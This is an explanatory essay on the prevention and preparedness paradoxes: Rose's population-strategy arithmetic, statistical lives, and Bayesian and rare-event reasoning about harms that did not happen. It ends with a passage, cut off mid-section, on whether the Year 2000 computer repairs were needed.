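# The prevention paradox and the invisibility of averted harms

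## Two problems that share the name "prevention paradox"

A preventive measure is an action people take to stop a harm, or make it less likely, before it occurs. Examples include vaccination, seat belts, levees and software repairs. When such a measure works, people looking back see what it cost but not the harm it prevented. Typically, specialists forecast a danger, other people do the work to prevent it, the feared date or season passes quietly, and critics call the work a waste. This happened after engineers repaired the world's computers for the year 2000, and within weeks in some countries that closed shops early against Covid-19. The critics may be right, because some forecasts are wrong and some measures do nothing, but a quiet outcome looks much the same whether they are right or wrong.

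People often use the name "prevention paradox" for the way successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been serious. This problem is also called the preparedness paradox. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally used "prevention paradox" for a different problem, which concerns how the benefit of prevention is divided among the people who take part. That problem would remain even if everyone could see that the measure had worked.

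### Rose's paradox

Rose, who worked at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, described his paradox in a 1981 article on heart disease and developed it in a lecture he published in 1985. The lecture compares two ways of preventing disease. In the high-risk strategy, doctors screen people and treat those most likely to fall ill. In the population strategy, a government or health service tries to lower everyone's risk a little, for instance by making non-smoking normal. Rose saw why doctors prefer the high-risk strategy. It gives both patient and doctor a special reason to act, and it directs scarce time to where the need is greatest. But he thought it could do less than its supporters hoped, and he illustrated this with figures from Alberman and Berry on the age of mothers whose babies have Down's syndrome.

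| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

Mothers under 30 have the lowest risk but about half the cases, while mothers of 40 and over have 13%. In 100,000 births, these rates imply about 55 affected babies among the 78,000 born to the younger women and about 14 among the 1,000 born to the older ones. The younger group has more cases because it is 78 times larger, although an older mother's risk is some twenty times higher. A screening programme for women of 40 and over would therefore miss most cases, even if it detected every case among them.

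Heart disease showed a similar pattern. In a British prevention trial, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of heart disease. Over five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men in the trial. Yet this high-risk group accounted for only 12% of the attacks. Rose wrote that he had long congratulated himself on his own low coronary risk, until he learned that coronary heart disease was still the most common cause of death for men like him.

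Some authors use "prevention paradox" for this arithmetic alone. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, for example, uses it to mean that most of a disease's burden comes from people at low or moderate risk. Rose's own definition is that a measure of great benefit to the population "offers little to each participating individual". Using data from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease, he calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%, but few people would ever notice a difference. The converse also holds: a measure that does a great deal for a small group at high risk may do little for the health of the population, as Franzkowiak points out in *Präventionsparadox*, an entry in a German public-health glossary.

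None of this is logically contradictory, since a small benefit to each of a large number of people adds up to a large benefit. People still find this hard to keep in mind. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John describes a prominent epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk in favour of population strategies, then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why they bothered with people like his friend when there were boy racers to catch, a question his own talk had answered. John prefers to explain the slip as a conflict between ethical aims rather than as irrationality. People have good reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to do the most good overall, and sometimes they can't do both. If he is right, better statistics will not remove the discomfort.

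Rose was more concerned with motive. Most people reached by a population measure "were going to be all right anyway", at least for many years, and people mostly act for large, immediate rewards. Someone who takes the doctor's advice will probably be no healthier next year than someone who ignores it. Doctors also lose heart. Many who took up anti-smoking advice with enthusiasm gave up hope when only 5 or 10% of their patients stopped, a success rate well below what they expected from treatment. Rose and his colleagues had seen much better results with men who knew they had a particular reason to stop. They had screened some 20,000 London civil servants, selected about 1,500 smokers at especially high risk and counselled a random half of them.

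Rose put more weight on social approval and norms than on information, which he did not expect to supply the missing motive. He argued that once non-smoking is normal and food companies have adapted to a new diet, individuals no longer need to make an effort. Later critics objected that population strategies can widen inequality. According to Franzkowiak, Frohlich and Potvin argued in 2008 that better-educated people with a low initial risk tend to gain most from these strategies.

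Rose also saw that when each person benefits only slightly, even rare side effects can outweigh the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications occurred in only about one person in a thousand each year. He was therefore somewhat willing to presume that removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke, is safe, but he put the burden of proof on people who propose adding something new, such as a drug or a vaccine.

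### The preparedness paradox

In the preparedness paradox, a community prepares well, suffers little, and wrongly concludes afterward that the danger had been small. Rose's paradox doesn't depend on such a mistake, because his participants can be right about everything and still lack a motive to take part.

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee in 1949 to describe a dilemma over money, in which the army could not do without military readiness but readiness was expensive enough to threaten the country with bankruptcy. The idea that now goes by the name also circulated under other labels. The line that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens" was published in the BMJ in 1996. The Conversation's *The rule of rescue*, by the same author, repeats it, and *The paradox of prevention* gives it in full. British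 health officials had worried about the same thing half a century earlier. According to *Vaccinating Britain* (2019), a history of mass vaccination, diphtheria deaths fell from 2,480 in 1940 to 49 in 1950, and officials feared that parents who no longer saw the disease would stop immunising their children. Franzkowiak notes that writers on vaccination already use "prevention paradox" in a different sense from Rose's, to describe how a disease fades from public awareness while the vaccine's side effects come to look worse than the illness.

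Covid-19 brought this second sense to a mass audience. In April 2020 Christian Drosten, a virologist whom many Germans blamed for business closures, told the Guardian that people saw the hospitals coping and could not understand why their shops had to shut. "This is the prevention paradox," he said, as quoted by CodeBlue, a health news site. Business Insider reported a protest against the restrictions in Berlin at about the same time. Drosten replied that the doubters looked only at Germany and not at New York or Spain. In effect he was offering them a comparison group, meaning people or places without the measure, whose outcomes stand in for what would have happened.

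Other writers made the same point. A writer in Maclean's predicted in *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention* that the better a country flattened the curve of infections, the more its people would ask whether they had needed to try so hard. Boudry (2020), in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, worried about the lessons people would draw before the next, perhaps worse, pandemic. By July, Sturmberg, Tsasis and Hoemeke (2020) had applied Rose's name to the newer meaning as well. In *COVID-19*, they observed that people undervalue or resent the benefits of prevention because those benefits are hidden, and called this "a modern-day example of Rose's prevention paradox".

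That stretches Rose's definition, though the pandemic also raised the problem he described. A healthy twenty-year-old who stayed at home gave up a good deal for a small reduction in her own risk, and she could have objected to that even if she accepted every forecast the epidemiologists made. The people Drosten described objected instead because they doubted that there had been much to fear.

These discussions often include an idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, now usually called the self-defeating prophecy, which is a prediction that fails to come true because it changes what people do. Merton (1948) defined it in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". It is the counterpart of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false prediction that comes true because people believe it. Merton illustrated the self-fulfilling kind with an imagined bank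 in 1932, which is sound until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. He had also described the self-defeating kind in 1936, when, according to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, he called it the "self-defeating prediction". Econlib's example is the warning that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation less likely.

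Merton also noticed that once the bank has failed, whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof of having been right from the beginning. The preparedness paradox involves the opposite error. When the feared event does not occur, sceptics take its absence as proof that the forecaster was wrong. In both cases people treat the outcome as a test of the forecast, although the forecast helped to produce that outcome.

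The self-defeating prophecy and the preparedness paradox are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. In a self-defeating prophecy, a forecast leads people to act, and their action produces a different result. This can happen without anyone misjudging anything, as when a town evacuates before a flood and thanks the forecasters afterwards. The preparedness paradox is the misjudgement, and it can occur without a prophecy. A maintenance crew may replace worn parts on schedule without ever issuing a warning, and a new manager who sees ten years without a breakdown may still doubt that the crew is needed.

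### Fifty lives among 100,000

Rose came close to the second problem in a remark that connects the two paradoxes. He wrote that grateful patients are few in preventive medicine because "success is marked by a non-event", meaning that a harm people had predicted or feared did not happen.

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying this year, and that a preventive measure halves the risk. Without the measure about 100 of them would die. With it about 50 do. Those first 100 deaths are the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had one thing, here the measure, been different. The averted harm is the harm that would have occurred without the measure and did not occur with it:

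averted harm = deaths without the measure − deaths with it = 100 − 50 = 50.

At the end of the year 99,950 people are alive. If the measure itself harmed no one, 99,900 of them would have lived anyway and 50 are alive because of it, but nobody can tell which 50. Each survivor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance (50 in 99,950) of being one of them. Survivors will reasonably conclude that the measure probably made no difference to them, and nearly all of them will be right. These figures illustrate Rose's paradox, because the measure halves the death toll but raises each person's chance of surviving the year from 99.9% to 99.95%.

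The preparedness paradox arises when people look back at the same figures. The records for that year show 50 deaths. The other 50 never happened, so the figure of 100 is only an estimate. Partial success can therefore look like failure, since the only cases on record are those the measure did not prevent. In a smaller place, even the total is little help in judging whether the measure worked. A town of 2,000 people would expect two deaths without the measure and one with it, and such numbers vary by that much from year to year by chance alone.

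If somebody could produce a reliable list of the 50 people spared, the preparedness paradox would disappear, because the averted harm would be as visible as the deaths. Rose's paradox would remain, because each of the 100,000 people had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being on the list when they decided whether to take part. Better measurement can therefore correct the error of hindsight without giving people a strong personal motive to participate.

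Side effects make the difficulty worse. If the measure killed one person in 2,000, it would cause 50 deaths and cancel its whole benefit. A fatal complication a tenth as common would still kill five people. Doctors could sometimes trace those five deaths to the measure, but they could not identify the people it saved.

### Statistical and identified lives

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the standard terms for this anonymity in 1968. An identified life belongs to a known person in danger. A statistical life is one fewer death, on average, in a group whose members each face a small risk. The 50 people in the example are statistical lives. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and he expected small donations for her to swamp the post office. Then he imagined a report that, without a sales tax,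 the hospitals of Massachusetts would decline and preventable deaths would rise by a barely perceptible number. He expected few people to weep or donate in response.

In a later, real case, people sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, or "Baby Jessica" as newspapers called her, a small child trapped in a well in Texas. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, a paper on how people treat identifiable victims, compares this with preventive health care for children, where the same money might have saved hundreds of lives.

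Econlib recounts Schelling's example of a community that will spend millions of dollars to rescue someone from a mine but refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. Schelling did not regard this difference as a simple error. He argued that accepting a slight risk of dying on the road is different from abandoning a known person in distress. Proportion also seems to play a large part, since a rescue can save everyone in danger, while a guardrail saves one of the thousands of people who drive past it.

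Schelling made the two comparable by putting a price on risks instead of on people. If each of the 100,000 would pay $1,000 for the measure, together they would pay $100 million for 50 lives, or $2 million per statistical life. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and governments now routinely use it to judge spending on safety. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, traces the term to Schelling's essay and suggests that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of valuing life but, in Banzhaf's view, only made them more complicated.

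Beforehand, no one knows who will die or whom the measure will save. A death then turns a statistical life into an identified one, with a name and a family, but a person saved by prevention remains anonymous. *The rule of rescue* could not name a single person who was certain to benefit from a preventive policy, and asked how a television series about prevention would keep its audience: "Tune in next week to see if Bev's blood pressure is still down!"

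### Risk compensation

Risk compensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks, is often confused with the preparedness paradox. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster because he relies on them, even though he still knows that crashes are dangerous. People who compensate in this way give the protective measure full credit, or too much, whereas people affected by the preparedness paradox give it too little.

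The consequences also differ. If the 100,000 people responded to their measure by exposing themselves to twice as much danger, deaths would return to about 100 and the measure would no longer prevent any, although people would have gained whatever the extra exposure was worth to them. Under the preparedness paradox, the measure still saves 50 lives this year, but voters or managers who think the danger was imaginary may stop paying for it, which would put lives at risk next year.

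A levee can produce both effects. After decades without a flood, some people come to believe the land behind it won't flood and build houses there, so a breach would destroy more than before. Others decide the river was never much of a threat and object to paying to maintain the levee, which makes a breach more likely.

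## What it proves when a predicted harm does not happen

The critic's case against a preventive measure usually runs like this:

1. Forecasters predicted a serious harm.
2. The harm did not occur.
3. So it would not have occurred without the measure either.
4. So the measure was unnecessary.

The first two statements are often true. The argument fails at the third, because what happened with the measure in place does not show what would have happened without it. The forecast was often conditional too. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall unless someone replaces its cables, and workers replace them, the standing bridge does not prove her wrong.

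When a predicted harm does not happen, that is sometimes good evidence that the forecast was wrong or the preventive measure unnecessary. If the forecaster said the harm would come whatever anyone did, its absence refutes the forecast. If people barely carried out the measure, what happened is a fair guide to what would have happened without it. A critic's conclusion may also be right even when the argument for it is bad. Even where the harm would have occurred, people may have done more than they needed to, as when a town that needed a two-metre levee builds a six-metre one. This is over-prevention, which means spending more on preventing a harm than the reduction in expected harm is worth.

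Defenders of prevention draw the opposite conclusion from critics, arguing that because we took the measure and nothing happened, the measure worked. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, an essay on the Year 2000 computer scare, retells an old joke about this reasoning, in which a seller of tiger repellent in New York City cites the absence of tigers as evidence of its quality. The joke works because everyone knows that New York has no tigers to repel. Most people don't know whether a new virus or a hidden software fault would have caused harm without the measure.

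The critic and the defender of a preventive measure are both guessing what would have happened without it. The critic assumes that the outcome would have been much the same, and the defender assumes that the forecast would have come true.

### How far a quiet outcome should change anyone's mind

The absence of a predicted harm is still a kind of evidence, and its strength can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

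Suppose that someone thinks it 50% likely that a hazard is real. If it is real, the harm stays away with probability 0.9 when people take the measure and 0.1 when they do not. If the hazard is not real, the harm stays away for certain. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the hazard was real is

with the measure: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

without the measure: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

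When a predicted harm does not happen, that is strong evidence against the hazard if nobody acted to prevent it, but almost no evidence if people took a measure that usually works. With such a measure in place, confidence in the hazard falls only slightly, wherever it started. Someone who was 90% sure the hazard was real ends at about 89%, and someone who was 10% sure ends at about 9%. Believers and sceptics can therefore see the same outcome, reason correctly, and still disagree almost as much as before.

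The computer-security specialist Geer (2015) describes a member of the public who tells him that if a digital disaster were all that likely, "it would have happened by now", and that each quiet day makes one less likely ever to come. This is partly right, because each quiet period is weak evidence against the danger, and that evidence accumulates. But the better the protection, the longer people must wait before the absence of harm is strong evidence about the danger. For example, if a hazard that would recur every year starts with a 50% probability of being real, and a measure stops it nine times in ten, ten quiet years lower that probability to about 26%. If the measure stops it 99 times in 100, ten quiet years lower the probability only to about 47%, the same as one quiet year with the less effective measure.

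In the example so far, the measure works if the hazard is real. But the measure may not work, and the absence of harm is evidence about whether it does. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the hazard is real and the measure works, and a 25% chance that the hazard is real and the measure is useless, so that harm is as likely as if people had done nothing.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a quiet outcome | After |
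| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real hazard, measure works | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
| Real hazard, useless measure | 25% | 0.1 | 3% |
| No real hazard | 50% | 1.0 | 67% |

The probability that the hazard was real and the measure useless falls from 25% to about 3%, because escaping harm would then have taken luck. A defender of the measure can therefore say that if the danger was real, the measure very probably worked (90%), but he can't say that the danger was real. The probability of a real danger has dropped from 50% to 33%, a much larger fall than in the simpler example, because doubt about the measure makes the quiet outcome more informative about the hazard. A non-event is therefore stronger evidence against the hazard for people who distrust the measure than for people who have independent reasons to trust it.

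### Rare harms

In these examples, an unprotected hazard nearly always does damage. Many preventive measures address harms that are rare even among unprotected people, and in those cases the absence of harm proves even less.

A rule of thumb called the rule of three gives the limit. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If each trial has a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

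(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good above about 30 trials, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or to death. Depending on the size of the series, the data were still compatible with such an injury in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in 12 of every 100. By the same reasoning, 30 years without a flood show only that the yearly chance of one is probably below 10%. A river that floods once a century on average has about a 74% chance of going 30 years without a flood.

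The upper limit is the worst rate compatible with the data, not the most likely one. No surgeon would conclude from 25 unharmed patients that one appendix operation in eight ends in death or the loss of a limb. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that other knowledge is especially valuable when no events have occurred, and that using the 95% limit out of caution may backfire in later decisions. Treating that limit as the likely rate leads directly to over-prevention. The limit also applies only to the conditions under which people collected the data. Years without flooding behind a levee put an upper limit on the rate of flooding with the levee in place, but not on the rate without it.

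The safer a system is, the longer it takes to measure its safety. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence, the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a single death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Estimating such a rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths.

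Showing that a measure prevents a rare harm is harder again, because it means comparing two small rates. Suppose that the harm strikes 1 in 10,000 unprotected units a year, where a unit may be a person, a machine or a building, and that the measure halves this. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of unit-years needed in each group is roughly

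*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²
= 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A company with 1,000 protected machines and 1,000 unprotected ones would have to watch them for 470 years, and would expect about 47 accidents in the unprotected group and 23 or 24 in the protected group. A trial of more practical size, with 10,000 unit-years in each group, would have a 37% chance of recording no accidents in the unprotected group, and a manager could then truthfully say that the company had left those machines unprotected without any harm.

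Drug trials have the same statistical problem with side effects. A commentary published by INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, warns that researchers can fail to establish a real side effect if their trial has less than 80% power.

Analysts can partly avoid this problem by counting milder, more frequent harms. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing death or serious injury over the 5.4 million miles its driverless cars covered in Atlanta. Its cars had none, but this proves little, because drivers with the average human crash rate would also have had none about 30% of the time. The cars also had 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than expected for human drivers, a statistically significant difference. Using that difference as evidence about deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents the milder crashes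 also prevents fatal ones.

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is close to RAND's 275 million, although RAND's figure assumes no deaths over that distance. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same distance. This estimate of averted harm depends on how well the human drivers used for comparison represent what would have happened without Waymo's cars. Quartz (2026) gives three reasons for caution: the cars keep to city roads mapped in advance, severe crashes are still few, and much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also found that the cars crashed less often, at 1.28 crashes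 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The following table lists observations that can distinguish a successful measure from a useless one or an imaginary hazard more effectively than the mere absence of harm.

| Observation | Real hazard, measure works | Real hazard, useless measure | No real hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome with the measure | Mostly quiet | Harm | Quiet |
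| Comparison group without it | Harm | Harm | Quiet |
| Faults found during the work | Serious ones | Serious ones | Few, or harmless ones |
| Near misses | Some, stopped by the measure | Some, stopped by luck or by something else | Few or none |
| Partial failures | Harm where the measure was late or incomplete | Harm regardless of the measure | Little harm anywhere |

The comparison group is the most useful evidence because it comes closest to showing what would have happened without the measure. If similar places without the measure also avoid harm, the probability of a real hazard falls towards the 9% in the earlier example. But places without the measure may have faced less risk to begin with. If a firm skipped a repair because it had little equipment at risk, its lack of failures does not show what would have happened at other firms without the repair. This is the main difficulty in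 comparing countries that spent a lot on Year 2000 repairs with those that spent little. Trials address this problem by assigning the measure at random.

Faults found during the work can be good evidence that the hazard was real, even when everyone took the measure. Suppose inspectors would find serious faults in 80% of cases where the hazard is real and in 20% where it is not. Finding such faults multiplies the odds of a real hazard by four, which raises its probability from 47%, the figure after no harm occurred, to 78%. But somebody has to show that the faults would have done harm if left alone. A thousand wrong dates in printed reports matter less than one in a control system, and a repair team has an interest in reporting a large number of faults.

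A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. It shows that the danger can arise, and sometimes what stopped it, though people may take it as proof that the system is sound. Partial failures provide similar evidence. If half of a town's streets have new drains when a storm comes and only the other streets flood, the comparison is rough evidence that the drains worked, unless the flooded streets were on lower ground.

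### Was it needed, or was it reasonable?

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without the measure, we would know only whether it was needed. Whether the decision to adopt it was reasonable depends on what people could have known at the time.

Suppose that the harm in the first Bayesian example would cost $100 million. Beforehand, the hazard has a 50% chance of being real, and if it is real the measure cuts the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.1. The measure's expected benefit is therefore

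0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × $100 million = $40 million.

The measure is a good purchase at $10 million, even if somebody later proves that the hazard was imaginary, and a bad one at $60 million, even if the hazard turns out to be real and the measure saves the town. *Averting Disaster* illustrates this with an example from American football. In the 2010 Super Bowl, the coach Sean Payton had his team try a surprise short kick, a play that succeeds about 60% of the time when opponents don't expect it. It succeeded, and commentators called him gutsy. The essay suggests that many would have blamed him for losing the game if the kick had failed, although the odds would have been the same.

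Experiments suggest that people find it hard to separate the two questions, for two reasons. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more likely after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the standard experiments. Israeli students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some were told no outcome, while others were told that one of the four, often a false one, had really happened. Students who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In another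 experiment, students who had been told the result overestimated what they would have known without it.

Some of that shift could be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff acknowledged, since people can learn from an outcome how such events tend to go. Replications have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and a moderate effect, and two failures. One of the failures is *Hindsight Bias*, in which Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no clear difference, and only a small effect when they pooled every comparison. The two failures have similar designs and report their results in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent. The successful study and the Brazilian one both repeated the later experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know, so neither directly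 tests the result about the Gurkhas. If the bias does carry over to prevention, people who learn that no harm occurred will come to think it was never likely, and will judge the original decision as if its makers had faced a smaller danger than they did.

The other reason is outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, so it adds almost four years on average. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor had the same information in both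 cases.

This result has held up better. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Decisions that ended well scored 1.78, and decisions that ended badly scored 0.68. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said outcomes should not count, but in the larger sample only 44 people took that view, and even they rated the successes higher. Most of the others may see nothing wrong with judging by results, in which case explaining the bias to them will not remove it.

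On its own, outcome bias should help people who work in prevention, since a year without harm is a good outcome. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments helps explain why they get blamed anyway. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, people rated his choice 15.1 (on a scale from −30 to 30) if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. They judged him partly by the outcome he had passed up. A preventive measure resembles the certain $200, because people give up something known to avoid a gamble. If they later believe that the gamble would have turned out well, the measure looks wasteful. The raters in the experiment knew what the gamble would have paid, but people judging a preventive measure have to guess what would have happened without it.

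Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result gives them good reason to be suspicious, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. A citizen who can't see an agency's forecasts may reasonably think worse of it after a disaster. When no disaster happens, she has much less evidence to judge the agency by, and governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that turned out well.

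### Can anyone refute a claim of averted harm?

Critics also complain, more generally, that no possible observation could count against a claim of averted harm. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes this argument rigorously for computer security. No observation can show that a system is secure, although a successful attack shows that it is insecure. Nobody can therefore refute an expert's claim that a countermeasure is necessary for security by producing a system that is secure without it. One successful attack can, however, disprove a claim that certain countermeasures are *sufficient*. According to *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, an abstract of the same argument, precautions can only "ratchet upward" as a result, because new attacks give reasons to add them and nothing gives a reason to remove any.

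Herley is right about claims in that absolute form, but most claims of averted harm are only that the harm would have been more frequent without the measure, and researchers can test that by comparing frequencies. If attackers break into accounts without a password rule no more often than accounts with one, and the numbers are large enough, the rule loses its justification, even though nobody has proved any account secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends a similar approach for the whole field. Following the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, it proposes that researchers revise a claim about security each time someone finds a counterexample.

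The complaint does apply to a defender who counts every result as support, saying that if no harm occurred, the measure worked, and if harm did occur, it would have been worse without the measure. Under the rules of probability, these results can't both be support. If the absence of harm makes it more likely that the measure works, harm must make it less likely. In the example with three hypotheses, harm despite the measure would cut the chance that the hazard is real and the measure works from 25% to 10%, and raise the chance that the measure is useless from 25% to 90%.

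"It would have been worse" can be true even when some harm occurs, since many measures only reduce a harm. The claim becomes testable if its defender predicts numbers in advance. Suppose he says that 100 people in a large population will die without the measure and 50 with it. If 98 die with the measure in place, that is strong evidence against his claim. If 50 die, the result matches his prediction, but the estimate of 100 still needs support from a comparison group or from past years. Sometimes no such evidence exists, because everyone took the measure at once against a new danger and nobody recorded the faults and near misses along the way. A sceptic can then fairly call the claim untested, but the absence of the predicted harm gives him hardly any more reason to call it false.

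## Was the Year 2000 computer repair necessary?

The Y2K repair, which prepared the world's computers for the year 2000, is probably the best-known preventive measure that people later called a waste of money. Engineers worked on it for years, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Nearly every large organisation in the English-speaking world had taken part, so the best evidence about whether the work was needed comes from tests engineers ran beforehand, systems nobody repaired, and countries and firms that did less.

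### The fault and its repair

Early programmers wrote years with two digits because computer memory was expensive. *New Initials, Old Issues*, by the historian Zachary Loeb (2026), illustrates the result with a program that calculates ages. In 1999, the program subtracts 50 from 99 and correctly gives the age of someone born in 1950 as 49. In 2000, it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. It might then keep running with the wrong age, corrupt a database by storing it, or stop working, and engineers could seldom predict which. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971, but American standards for exchanging data allowed them, and most programmers assumed that their programs would be out of use long before 2000.

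In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas describes several related faults. Some personal computers reset their clocks to 1980 when the century changed. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. Other programmers knew that most century years are not leap years but forgot that those divisible by 400 are, so their programs left out 29 February 2000.

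The most lasting repair was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the data and every program that used it. A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the data unchanged and added a rule for interpreting two-digit years, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing works only until dates pass the end of the window, and connected systems must all use the same window. Many organisations replaced their old systems. Others set the computer's clock back so that its date stayed before 2000.

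Engineers had to find out what systems they had before they could repair anything. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once spoke to 60 computing directors from a large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors.

### What the work cost

The US spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The $100 billion figure came from the Commerce Department. *Y2K Aftermath* also quotes higher estimates of $134 billion from International Data Corporation and $150 to $225 billion from the Gartner Group, both market-research firms.

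World totals are much less certain. People often quote $300 to $600 billion. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American response for the White House, called early estimates in that range "pretty much guesses" in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He thought $200 billion was more likely, based on an assumption that the US accounted for roughly half of the world's spending. Thomas gives $300 to $500 billion but admits that the evidence is poor.

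It is also unclear how much of this money to count as the cost of prevention. Koskinen says that many organisations replaced old systems they would have replaced within two or three years anyway. If a firm bought a $10 million system in 1999 instead of 2002, buying early cost it only about $1.4 million at 5% interest. Some suppliers also sold replacements that nobody needed. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment as safe for 2000 although they knew it contained no clock.

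### What the repairers found

The Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. It relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, so its report mainly supports the claim that the decision was reasonable at the time. Tests are better evidence of whether the repairs were needed, because they show what unrepaired systems did when the date reached 2000.

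In one of Thomas's examples, the food company Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that ran its production lines. Of these, 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) would have gone wrong in 2000. Kraft regarded every controller as critical, because if one failed, the company would have to stop the process and might have to destroy undercooked food. The hazard was real, but it affected only about one controller in 280. Whether the search paid for itself depends on how much it cost to check the others.

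Chrysler had a more serious result in 1997, when it turned the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so nobody could enter or leave, and the workers' time clocks stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tested the date 1 January 2000 on its reactor's computers, which failed to recognise it and shut the reactor down. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped.

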